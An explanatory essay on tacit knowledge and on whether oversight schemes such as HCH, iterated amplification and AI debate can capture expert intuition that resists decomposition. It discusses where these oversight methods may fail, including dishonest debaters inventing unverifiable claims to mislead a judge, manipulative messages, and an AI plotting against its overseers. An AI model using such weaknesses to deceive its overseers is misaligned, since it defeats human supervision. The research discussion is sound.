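# Tacit knowledge and intuition that cannot be broken into explicit steps, and what this means for oversight by decomposition

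## What tacit knowledge is, and how oversight by decomposition works

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully state. A radiologist may sense that a shadow on a scan is a tumour before being able to say why, and a mathematician may guess a formula long before proving it. Philosophers have written about such knowledge since the 1940s. It now also matters for AI safety, because several proposals for supervising AI systems rely on decomposition, which means splitting a task or an argument into smaller questions that people can answer or check separately. If some expert knowledge cannot be split up this way, such supervision may miss it.

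### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an article on later uses of the idea, calls this slogan gnomic. Polanyi gave the example that people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot say how.

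Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explained why the two can come apart. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on its features without attending to them. Polanyi called the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary. Some of the clues a person relies on lie beyond experience altogether, such as the contractions of the eye muscles; others are in plain view at the edge of attention. Relying on a clue does not require being able to single it out, so a person can be right and have nothing to report. Turning to look at the clues can even spoil the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on the fingers and seizes up. Polanyi thought that scientific discovery works in the same way. Intuition, a judgement that arrives without reasoning the person can report, was for him an everyday skill of guessing with some chance of being right. (He also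 held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, which is a much larger claim.)

Polanyi cited one experiment, in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables preceded a shock. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. Polanyi relied more on ordinary perception, where he thought the evidence was richer.

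Two decades earlier, Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and denied that the second reduces to the first. In his example, a clever chess player teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would raise the same difficulty. Ryle's point was that a person can have the description of a skill without having the skill. He still thought skill could be described, and held that one can always in principle explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He pointed out that people argued skilfully before Aristotle, and that logicians extracted the formulas later.

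In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism, the view that Ryle had attacked. On their account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a woman knows how to swim when she knows of some way of swimming that she could swim that way, and grasps that way practically, not just from watching someone else. Critics find "practically" obscure, and Stephens and Felix (2020), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, object that psychologists treat skills and stateable facts as different kinds of memory. This dispute matters little for AI oversight, because an intellectualist can agree that the swimmer knows something she cannot put into words. Stanley himself quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that knowing how to do a thing differs from knowing how to explain it.

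Whether anyone could ever put tacit knowledge into words depends on what prevents it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds on roughly that basis. His first study followed scientists learning to build a new type of laser.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Either someone is keeping it secret, or the expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to be told. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a laser that already worked in the United States. Written sources alone were never enough, and everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. For example, a certain electrical lead had to be short, and some builders got this right by copying existing machines without knowing it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that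 if nobody knew about the lead, it is odd to call this knowledge, and the objection seems fair. The case also shows that a competent result can depend on something nobody knows, which questioning people would not reveal.

Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. According to Polanyi, a cyclist corrects an angle of imbalance α at speed v by steering towards the side of the imbalance along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No person can ride by working this out, though Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might be able to.

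Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. One of Collins's examples, quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), is riding a bicycle through traffic. The physician Stephen Henry gives a medical example in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). Before a doctor can use a decision chart to diagnose a rash, the patient must find the rash bad enough to see a doctor, and that threshold varies between cultures. The doctor must also be able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn to choose the right chart.

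Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but not collective tacit knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". Language is one of his main examples of the collective kind. Large language models have since become fluent by training on text, without anyone writing out the rules of usage, so a machine can evidently acquire a good deal of collective knowledge that no one has stated. Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so an expert's "I just can't say" is poor evidence of how much a patient questioner could learn from them.

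### Overseeing work that is too large to judge whole

An AI system learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it did. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists the usual sources of this signal. Sometimes a program can compute it, as with the score in a game of Go. Otherwise a person demonstrates the task or judges the AI's attempt at it. Neither human method works when the task is designing a complicated transit system or managing every detail of a large computer network's security, because no one can do such a job alone or tell from looking at a finished attempt whether it is good.

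Decomposition is meant to help by sparing the overseer (the person, or person with AI assistants, whose judgements train or check the system) from having to take in the whole task. The task is split into questions, and those into smaller questions, until somebody can answer each one directly. These direct answers are called leaf judgements. The approach rests on a hypothesis called factored cognition, which holds that many workers can do complex thinking together even if each sees only a small, self-contained piece.

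HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of oversight by decomposition. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave this name to a thought experiment in which a person receives a question and may put subquestions to copies of herself, who may do the same. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described HCH as one model of what a good answer is, namely the answer a human would give with more thought and more resources. The definition does not fix how long each copy thinks or how much of the problem each one sees. Expertise is hardest to use in the stricter versions, where each copy handles only a small piece of the problem.

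Iterated amplification uses the tree to train an AI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. People first demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and the AI learns to do these. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the AI can now handle, and the AI learns from the combined result to do the larger task by itself. "Defend this network", for instance, becomes "consider attacks on the servers", "consider attacks on the routers" and "consider how the two might interact". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the loop using M for the AI and Amp(M) for a person answering questions with M's help. M is trained to imitate Amp(M),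 which gives the person a better assistant and so improves Amp(M), and the training repeats. With unlimited data and perfect imitation, the process settles at HCH, where M and Amp(M) give the same answers.

OpenAI states two assumptions: that a person can identify the clear smaller parts of a task, and that a person can do the very small tasks. Its first experiments tested neither. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with a program in place of the human. The AI never saw the right answers, but it did about as well as one trained directly on them. This is evidence about how well the AI can learn, but the researchers chose problems they already knew how to solve by combining small deductions, so it doesn't show whether a radiologist's skill could be broken down in the same way.

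Debate requires less of the person. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. Asked where to go on holiday, one system, Alice, proposes Alaska and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never surveys all the considerations for and against each place. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it is in a given setting is an empirical question.

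Their example of counting primes shows how small the final judgement can be. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is false, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about seven rounds they disagree over a single number, such as 91. The judge divides 91 by 7 and finds that it isn't prime, so Alice loses. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n rounds, so the judge's work stays light even when the full count would be long. Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge who can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest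 amount of memory, however long it runs. In a small experiment with no human judge, two agents competed to convince a program that classified images of handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

All three schemes rest on the claim that an overseer needs to trust people only on small, easy judgements, because the method of combining those judgements supplies the rest. What the rest consists of differs between schemes. In HCH and iterated amplification, people also decide how to divide each question and combine the answers. In debate, the AI systems decide which point to press, and the person settles the last one.

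### Three meanings of "cannot be decomposed"

Someone who objects that expert judgement cannot be decomposed may mean any of the following:

(1) The expert cannot state how they reached the answer.

(2) No known set of small steps produces the answer.

(3) No set of small steps lets someone else check the answer.

Sense (1) describes a person, and it can be true while sense (2) is false. The cyclist does not know how she stays upright, but Polanyi's formula exists, and a fast enough machine might ride by following it. Sense (2) depends on what anyone has worked out so far, so it can stop being true. Where it holds, iterated amplification would fail, because the small steps have to produce the answer. According to Hubinger, if trees of people cannot replicate "intuitive flashes of insight", and hard tasks need such flashes, the resulting AI will not be good enough at those tasks.

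Debate can still work under (2), since the AI systems may find their answers by any method, but it would fail under (3). Irving and colleagues make a related distinction between answers that are easy to compute and answers that are easy to check.

An everyday case shows (1) without (3). A woman at a railway station is certain she has seen someone she was at school with thirty years ago. If her husband asks how she knows, she can only say "it's her". He has never met the friend, but he can find out whether his wife is right by asking the stranger's name, which school she went to and in which years. Each question is small, and he can judge the answers without being good with faces. His check doesn't retrace any of the steps by which his wife recognized her friend.

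Now suppose that after talking with her friend for five minutes, the wife is equally certain that the friend is unhappy, although the friend said everything was fine. She can't explain this any better than she could explain the face, but this time her husband has no name or date to ask for. Two debaters could argue in front of him about whether the friend is unhappy, but unless they found some smaller fact to disagree about, he could only decide whether to trust his wife's impression.

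## The case that breaking up a task loses the expert's competence

The woman at the railway station talked with her friend for five minutes before she felt sure that the friend was unhappy. Suppose thirty strangers had instead each heard a different ten seconds of the conversation and written down what they noticed. All thirty notes might be accurate, yet none might mention the unhappiness. Critics of oversight by decomposition think much expert skill is like this, because the expert responds to the whole of something and a person who sees only one part can't.

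### The translation argument

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, used translation to make this point. A translator learns from a huge number of sentences in two languages, until a French sentence calls up an English one. What she learned is stored in the connections between her brain cells, much as a translation program's skill is stored in the numbers of a neural network. She can't inspect those connections to spell out what she knows. To use her skill, she needs the kind of input she learned from, which is a whole sentence with some context. If an overseer cuts the sentence up and gives the pieces to different people, none of them gets that input, so none can use the skill, even if they are all excellent translators.

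A fluent speaker reads the French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à Marie" as "He stood Marie up". Someone who sees only "un lapin" will translate it as "a rabbit", which is correct for the fragment. A dictionary of idioms would fix this case, but only because someone has listed the idiom. Nobody has listed everything that makes one correct translation sound natural and another stiff.

Paul Christiano, whose iterated amplification was being criticized, agreed that people cannot break some of their abilities into pieces, and credited the example to Wei Dai. He said he would break tasks down anyway. He wanted the pieces small because a longer message might manipulate the person reading it. In translation, no one would look at the whole sentence, so quality would fall. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to do little more than suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano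 hoped to recover lost abilities in other ways, such as learning from outside experts. He also never promised a system that could do everything a person can. According to William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the aim was only to match some known machine learning method while keeping the result safe.

That narrower aim doesn't remove the difficulty, because machine translators learn from pairs of whole sentences and so acquire the skill that people lose when the task is divided among them. A commenter raised this problem under *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 post in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The commenter wrote that the system might be safe with small pieces and might perform as well as its rivals with large ones, but could not do both. Christiano replied that he was competing only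 with certain techniques, chiefly reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score), and that copying human expertise raises different problems, perhaps without clean answers. The reply limits what he has to defend, but a developer choosing between two systems would still notice that one of them translates worse.

Christiano's list of possibly fatal flaws in the approach began with "important parts of cognition that are too big to safely learn from a human" but that nobody can safely decompose either. He gave $5,000, the largest share of the prize, to a post by Wei Dai and the discussion around it.

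That post applied the translation argument to dividing up a task. To turn "organise my mother's birthday" into smaller questions, a person has to understand the request and know how people go about such things. Much of this knowledge is as hidden from its owner as the translator's. When a task is too large for one person to take in, other people have to share the work of splitting it, and the hidden knowledge is lost there too. Wei Dai expected the resulting overseer to take everything too literally. People with a shallow grasp of a language often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so this overseer would misread requests without realising it. (His main worry was whether the wish to be helpful would survive the splitting, which is a matter of motive more than skill.) He doubted that outside experts could repair the damage, because a system that consults them must show them either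 whole tasks, which brings back the risk of manipulation, or fragments, which lose the same knowledge again.

### How little each person may see

The strength of the argument depends on the size of the pieces. In high-bandwidth oversight, as Saunders describes it, each person has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as the time allows. A translator in that position can read the sentence and translate it directly. It is still uncertain whether people can break larger jobs into pieces that fit these limits. In Saunders's example, someone has fifteen minutes to solve a problem from a mathematics textbook by delegating to people who don't understand the material and also have fifteen minutes each.

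In low-bandwidth oversight, each person sees only inputs from a limited set. The limit also covers answers to subquestions, though a person may pass material along without reading it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would not, but was unsure about sizes in between. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, so the safe figure lets each person see two words. Seven words give 10²⁸ possibilities, close to the unsafe figure. For pictures in sixteen shades of grey, Saunders puts the range at 6 to 24 pixels. He estimates that 10 to 38 words of typical English would fit, because it is more predictable than random words.

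With a set of this size, somebody could record a person's answer to every possible input once, and a computer could then look the answers up without the person. At one entry every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, 400 people could fill a table of 10⁸ entries in a year. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large arrangement of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. On his account, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that rather than learning to reason from humans.

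The table would still hold some tacit knowledge. A native English speaker knows at once that "strong tea" sounds right and "powerful tea" doesn't, usually without being able to say why, and needs only those two words to judge. But anything that depends on a third word has to come from the explicit method for combining entries.

So the translation argument is a serious objection to low-bandwidth oversight but a much weaker one to high-bandwidth oversight, where it applies only to skills that need more material than one person can take in. One example is perhaps an editor's sense of whether a nine-hundred-page novel is coherent. Saunders warns against confusing the two versions, because it is easy to find the high-bandwidth one plausible and then adopt Christiano's confidence, which was in the low-bandwidth one. Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work.

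### Flashes of insight

Showing experts the whole question does not help if the tree contains no expert who could answer it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem on the AI Alignment Podcast, in a passage that Rafael Harth quotes in his essay *Intuition*. Shah gave the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who would hear a very hard problem and answer it immediately. When asked how, Ramanujan said he had asked himself what the answer should be, seen that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on), and then asked himself which one. Shah thought this did not sound very decomposable, and that such flashes would be the hard cases for factored cognition.

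Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* used the story behind this example earlier. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved all puzzles of this kind, and said he had known the form of the answer the minute he heard the problem.

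It is possible to reach his answer by small steps. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Making the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, and rearranging that gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

The fraction (2n + 1)/2x must therefore be very close to √2. Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive points gives better and better approximations, and every second one fits the equation: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408. The last of these gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range.

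This puzzle is a poor example for Shah's purpose because mathematicians know the method, and a tree of people who had learned it could follow it. The objection is stronger for problems that nobody has a method for, because then no one in the tree has a reason to ask the subquestion that leads to an idea like the continued fraction. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* asked Christiano about this kind of creative insight, including ideas that arrive after years of thought, and he answered that it was the same case as translation. One difference is that the scheme can use the translator's skill as long as it lets her read the sentence, but it can use Ramanujan's only if he is one of the people in the tree.

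Harth argues more generally that intuition is not a special way of thinking. When someone reads "8 × 5", the answer appears, but they can't observe the process that produced it. The same is true of catching a ball or picturing a hammer. He suggests that people speak of intuition only when they cannot explain a result afterwards. He calls a mental operation a cognitive primitive if a person is aware of its result but not its inner steps, and he credits the term "primitive" to the AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout. Everyone has a library of these primitives. A professional chess player's library includes some that turn an arrangement of pieces into a sense of how promising it is, and Ramanujan's included one that turned certain problems into solutions.

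On this view, factored cognition can split a task only as far as the primitives. Harth thinks every such scheme contains a step that nobody can decompose, so it must either help people form new primitives or rely on those they already have. New primitives come from talent and long practice, often thousands of hours, which is far more time than anyone in the tree has. Starting with an expert provides a respectable set of primitives, but that set can't grow much afterwards. One person thinking for twenty years would form primitives that many copies, each thinking for an hour, would not.

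Eliezer Yudkowsky had put a similar challenge to Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined agents that each run for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. A second derivative alone can be explained as acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose the full technique because no everyday comparison would explain it to someone without calculus well enough for them to build anything with it. He could see how the agents might operate a computer that ran a smarter program, but then none of them would understand what the whole system was doing.

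Training the AI afresh in every round of iterated amplification may not enable it to form the new primitives if the people cannot. Yudkowsky compared amplification with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. AlphaGo improved over many rounds because the rules of Go determined who had won, so each round had an outside standard. In amplification, the AI learns to match the group's answers, and only the group can judge whether those answers are improving. If the group's thinking reaches a limit, further rounds do not take it past that limit. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He thought this was enough, because even people who each have only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He described the dispute as "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted experiments on simple tasks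 to settle it.

Asking the expert to spell out the steps can also do harm. Jan Kulveit's *Limits to Legibility* argues this, again using AlphaGo as the example. The program searches through sequences of moves and uses a neural network to score how promising each position is. Anyone can follow the search, since it is a list of board positions, but nobody can trace the score back to the huge number of past games it condenses. A programmer could make AlphaGo display a few continuations that happen to agree with the score, and a viewer might find them convincing while learning very little about why the program chose its move.

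Kulveit thinks people often do the same. In one of his examples, someone feels that a certain productivity system would not suit an acquaintance. Asked why, he mentions research he has read about on Twitter. When told the studies are weak, he gives up his opinion, even though it came from meeting about a hundred similar people. Kulveit also says that a Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player. These are thought experiments with no measurements behind them, but they describe a way decomposition can fail even when every expert cooperates. The overseer may receive clear steps that had nothing to do with the judgement, find a fault in them, and reject a judgement that was right.

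### Knowledge that nobody thinks to ask for

In a tree of questions, people contribute what they know only when someone asks them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, described this problem in a comment on "Hiding Complexity", another of Harth's essays. He pictures the mind as many small routines that are mostly idle until a particular situation triggers them. A programmer can work with the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because seeing a file path will remind her of an exception. Similarly, someone in a meeting may say nothing for half an hour until a colleague proposes an idea that she tried last week, and then speak up to say that it failed. In factored cognition, Byrnes says, she would have presented her report and left the room before the idea came up.

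Everyone in the tree could be shown every new idea and asked whether they have anything to add. With twenty people and a thousand ideas, that makes twenty thousand extra questions, and each person would have to see enough of each idea to recognise it. This would be feasible for some tasks with high-bandwidth oversight, but not with low-bandwidth oversight, since few ideas fit into two words. Harth had come to similar conclusions, but replied that a problem is not necessarily unsolvable.

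John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that a single subproblem can defeat decomposition if people cannot split it without missing something crucial. He grants that people divide some problems well, as production lines and competitive markets show. But anyone who relies on decomposition as the main way to make AI safe has to split every subproblem, and then all of their subproblems. If a project has 1,000 subproblems and people have a 99.9% chance of splitting each one properly, they have only about a 37% chance of splitting them all properly. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that people cannot work around any of them. In practice, people can often try a different split. Wentworth's conclusion therefore holds only if every route to the answer passes through a subproblem that people cannot split properly.

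Wentworth's evidence comes mostly from offices, with some from experiments by the research organisation Ought. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. An engineer who agreed with him recalled designing complicated devices in a team of about ten. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the software, and sometimes a problem with a chip went away once somebody saw that the customer's real requirement was different. One person had to know about lasers, software and customers to notice such things. The engineer was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed. These are recollections, and Wentworth called his essay a deliberately uncharitable rant, but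 anyone who has worked on such a team will probably recognise the description.

Wei Dai, although sceptical about HCH himself, objected that Wentworth was applying intuitions about human institutions to something quite different. Economists trace many inefficiencies in real organisations to members who want different things, but the copies in HCH all want the same thing and have unlimited free labour to coordinate their work. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of around twenty people where almost nobody was seeking personal advantage, and coordination was still hard because people lacked information about one another's work.

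Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely to be honest, but still spent hours each week negotiating what people could do. They then let everyone do as they liked and pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped. This supports Wentworth's view that shared goals alone do not make coordination easy. It also gives the other side some support, since one simple rule removed most of the trouble. Shah, who is more hopeful about such schemes than his Ramanujan example suggests, pointed out that when copies of one AI model fill every position, somebody has to design good working habits only once.

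This dispute does not affect the translation argument. Even if shared aims and free labour let the translators divide their work smoothly, none of them would have read the whole sentence.

### Whether tacit knowledge could ever become rules

All these objections could hold even if explicit steps exist that nobody has found yet. Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that much tacit knowledge is impossible to write down as rules. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones. The width depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used before, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Each quantity depends on all the others and varies continuously. Cheng holds that no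 number of "if this, then that" rules can capture this relationship. He therefore thinks Collins was wrong to say that people could in principle spell out how to ride a bicycle and are merely too slow to use the rules.

Cheng also argues that a set of readable rules that fully described a large language model would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Expert systems were much weaker than language models, so he concludes that no rules can express the abilities that language models have beyond those of expert systems.

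Neither argument works as it stands. Mathematicians routinely work with quantities that depend on one another, and engineers calculate them to whatever accuracy they need, usually by working forward in very small steps of time. Language models are also a counterexample. Cheng accepts that people understand every component of such a model. The model computes a long list of multiplications, additions and a few other simple functions, which a person with enough paper and patience could carry out by hand. The rules therefore exist, and the computer follows them every time the model produces a word.

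The historical argument depends on what "readable" means. If it means that a person can read each rule, then the model's sums qualify, and the failure of the rules that specialists dictated in the 1980s is irrelevant to them. If it means that a person can grasp the whole set, then Cheng has a case for the more modest claim that language models can do things that no set of rules a person could grasp would do. History makes that claim plausible, but it shows only that nobody has yet written a graspable set of rules that does those things.

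The modest claim is the one that matters for oversight, because an overseer needs steps that a person can judge. Earlier, Wei Dai could see only one way for a tree of people to match a modern translation program, which was for each person to act as a single artificial neuron and ignore everything they knew about what the words meant. Wentworth observed that people acting as transistors could likewise run any program, but that this would be useless for making AI safe.

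A network with a billion adjustable numbers does roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. A person doing one per second, day and night, would need about 63 years for a single word. Each calculation would be easy to check, but all of them could be correct even if the network mistranslated "Il a posé un lapin à Marie" ("He stood Marie up") as "He gave Marie a rabbit."

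## The case that explicit work can rebuild what is lost

People can often reach an expert's answer by a different route, even though simulating a translator's brain one calculation at a time would be a hopeless way to recover her skill. A calculating prodigy may see at once that 47 × 36 is 1,692. Someone without that ability can work out that 40 × 36 is 1,440 and 7 × 36 is 252, then add the two. This method gives the same answer without revealing how the prodigy reached it.

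Christiano hopes that oversight by decomposition can work like this in general. He accepts that a group whose members see only small pieces will lose some skills. He cares about whether the group is still universal, meaning that enough of its small steps, put together, can match any reasoning that works. Similarly, a very simple computer can run any program that a complicated one can, given enough time and memory, because its few operations are enough to imitate all the others. If human reasoning has a similar core, a table of people's answers to small questions could produce sophisticated thought when consulted often enough. Christiano guessed that if iterated amplification works well at all, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core that people understand explicitly and a 50% chance that it will use a messier one learned from humans.

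Wei Dai asked why this would need people at all if they have to follow explicit rules on tiny inputs, since a programmer could give those rules to a computer. Christiano answered that people may be able to write down a method that works but is far too slow to run. Iterated amplification could then train an AI on small cases, followed by larger ones built from them, until it predicts the method's results without running every step. He also thought that a person brings more to reading even a short phrase than a hand-written rule does.

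This would solve the problem that a person would need 63 years to calculate one word of a translation, but only if someone can first describe a method that translates well.

### Knowing whatever another system knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define what it would take for a group to be good enough. He compares a system A that answers questions, such as a team of people or a debate with a human judge, with another computation, C. C may be a program that never states an opinion, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from its behavior. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. The observer can say the program "knows" 113,327 is prime. Similarly, someone who assumes a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves which positions it considers good. Christiano calls this ascribing beliefs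 to C, and he allows any reasonable way of doing it.

The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. Let X be some quantity, and let E_A[X] and E_C[X] be the values that A and C expect it to have. An outside observer has expectations too, written E. A dominates C, in the observer's eyes, if for every such X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

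The left side is the value the observer expects X to have after she learns the fact Φ, and the right side is what she then expects A's estimate to be. The equation therefore holds when she defers to A's estimate, whatever else she learns about what A and C believe.

For example, suppose A gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and C gives 80%. An observer who sees both estimates and settles on 30% thinks A's estimate already reflects all the useful information in C. If she settles on 45% instead, she thinks C contains some useful information that A missed. A is ascription universal if it dominates every computation C. No fixed system could do this because there is always a more capable C, so A may use more resources when C is more complex. Ideally, A would need only slightly more resources than C.

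In the railway station example, C is the woman, X is whether her friend is unhappy, and A is a group of strangers who each heard ten seconds of the conversation. Suppose the group puts the chance of unhappiness at 20% and the woman puts it at 90%. Anyone who would move from 20% at all after hearing her opinion does not regard the group as universal.

Christiano recognized that limiting what each person may see removes knowledge that they can use only on larger inputs, so an observer who has that knowledge will not find the group universal. He suggested judging the group instead from an "impoverished" point of view, that of an observer who also lacks this knowledge. He thought this was probably all right but admitted that it risked begging the question. A commenter objected that the sensible default is not to trust the view of someone who knows less than you do. Christiano replied that if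 somebody showed you that a person who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to behave well, you should be fairly reassured, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

That reply is reasonable if the worry is an AI that plots against its overseers, which was Christiano's main concern, but it doesn't help with lost expertise. A group that knows no French will produce bad French translations even if it satisfies an observer who doesn't know French either.

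### Arguing a picture down to one pixel

Recognising a cat is a good test of whether explicit work can replace tacit skill, because nearly everyone can do it and hardly anyone can say how. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano's description of a game he tried, inspired by Irving's work on debate. Two debaters argue about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this by saying that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims become simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify pictures by working through the same claims in reverse, from pixels to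 "cat".

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a version with photographs of cats and dogs. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must now explain that too, and each new lie has to fit everything already said. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew what they were doing, but they left formal experiments for later.

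The number of rounds need not be large. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many pixels are dark in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) in total. As in the debate about counting primes, they can halve the disputed region in each round, so after 20 rounds it is a single pixel. A picture with a million times as many pixels would need only about 20 more rounds.

This works for dark pixels because the count for the whole picture is the sum of the counts for its parts. "This is a cat" doesn't divide in the same way. Before the debaters can argue about pixels, they need general claims such as "cats have pointed ears", which the judge can't check by looking at any pixel in the picture. If Bob denies the claim, the judge has to rely on what she already knows about cats. The debaters can remind her of facts or teach her new ones, but she needs some way to tell whether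 what they teach her is true.

People who played the game ran into this problem. One player, arguing honestly for a cat, pointed out that the animal had tortoiseshell colouring, which dogs do not have. The player realised that a judge who didn't know this would have had to take it on trust, and that a dishonest debater could invent similar facts. The player also worried that both sides might agree a patch was dark but disagree about whether it was a nose or chest fur, which revealing the pixel would not settle.

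The same is true of the experiment with handwritten digits, in which debate helped a judge program classify images from six pixels. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge in advance on 30,000 batches of 128 digits with all but a few pixels hidden. The judge could interpret six pixels only because of what it had learned from those 3.84 million examples, which was stored in the connections of a neural network. The experiment shows that debaters can choose good evidence for a judge who already has the tacit skill, but it leaves open whether explicit claims could replace that skill.

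Wei Dai thought the game would work only when the judge could explicitly understand the difference between the categories. He suggested replacing the cats and dogs with photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends can tell them apart, often without knowing what the difference is, so a debater would probably be unable to tell the judge what to look for.

A very able debater might still find, by measuring hundreds of labelled photographs, that one person's mouth is slightly wider in proportion to her nose. The judge could check that ratio without being good at recognising faces. But many skills depend on dozens of weak clues at once, and a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. This works well when the evidence from each clue can simply be added together.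 The researchers do not know whether it works when the importance of one clue depends on the others, as it probably does with faces.

### Borrowing expertise

The debater with the photographs rebuilt the friends' skill partly by learning from examples that the friends had labelled. This is Christiano's second route, in which a group that cannot work out French from small questions can consult a translator or study a large collection of translated sentences. The group can store what it learns for later use, and the store can hold as much as an ordinary machine learning system would have learned. Christiano granted that dealing with outsiders remains risky because their messages could be manipulative, but he hoped at least to separate that risk from the training of the AI.

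Wei Dai thought that this only moved the problem, because the group must still choose whether to show the expert whole sentences or fragments. He also asked what the group would still contribute. If its knowledge of French and its understanding of what people mean by their requests both come from outside, the group does little more than follow instructions literally, and a developer might as well train an AI on the outside material directly.

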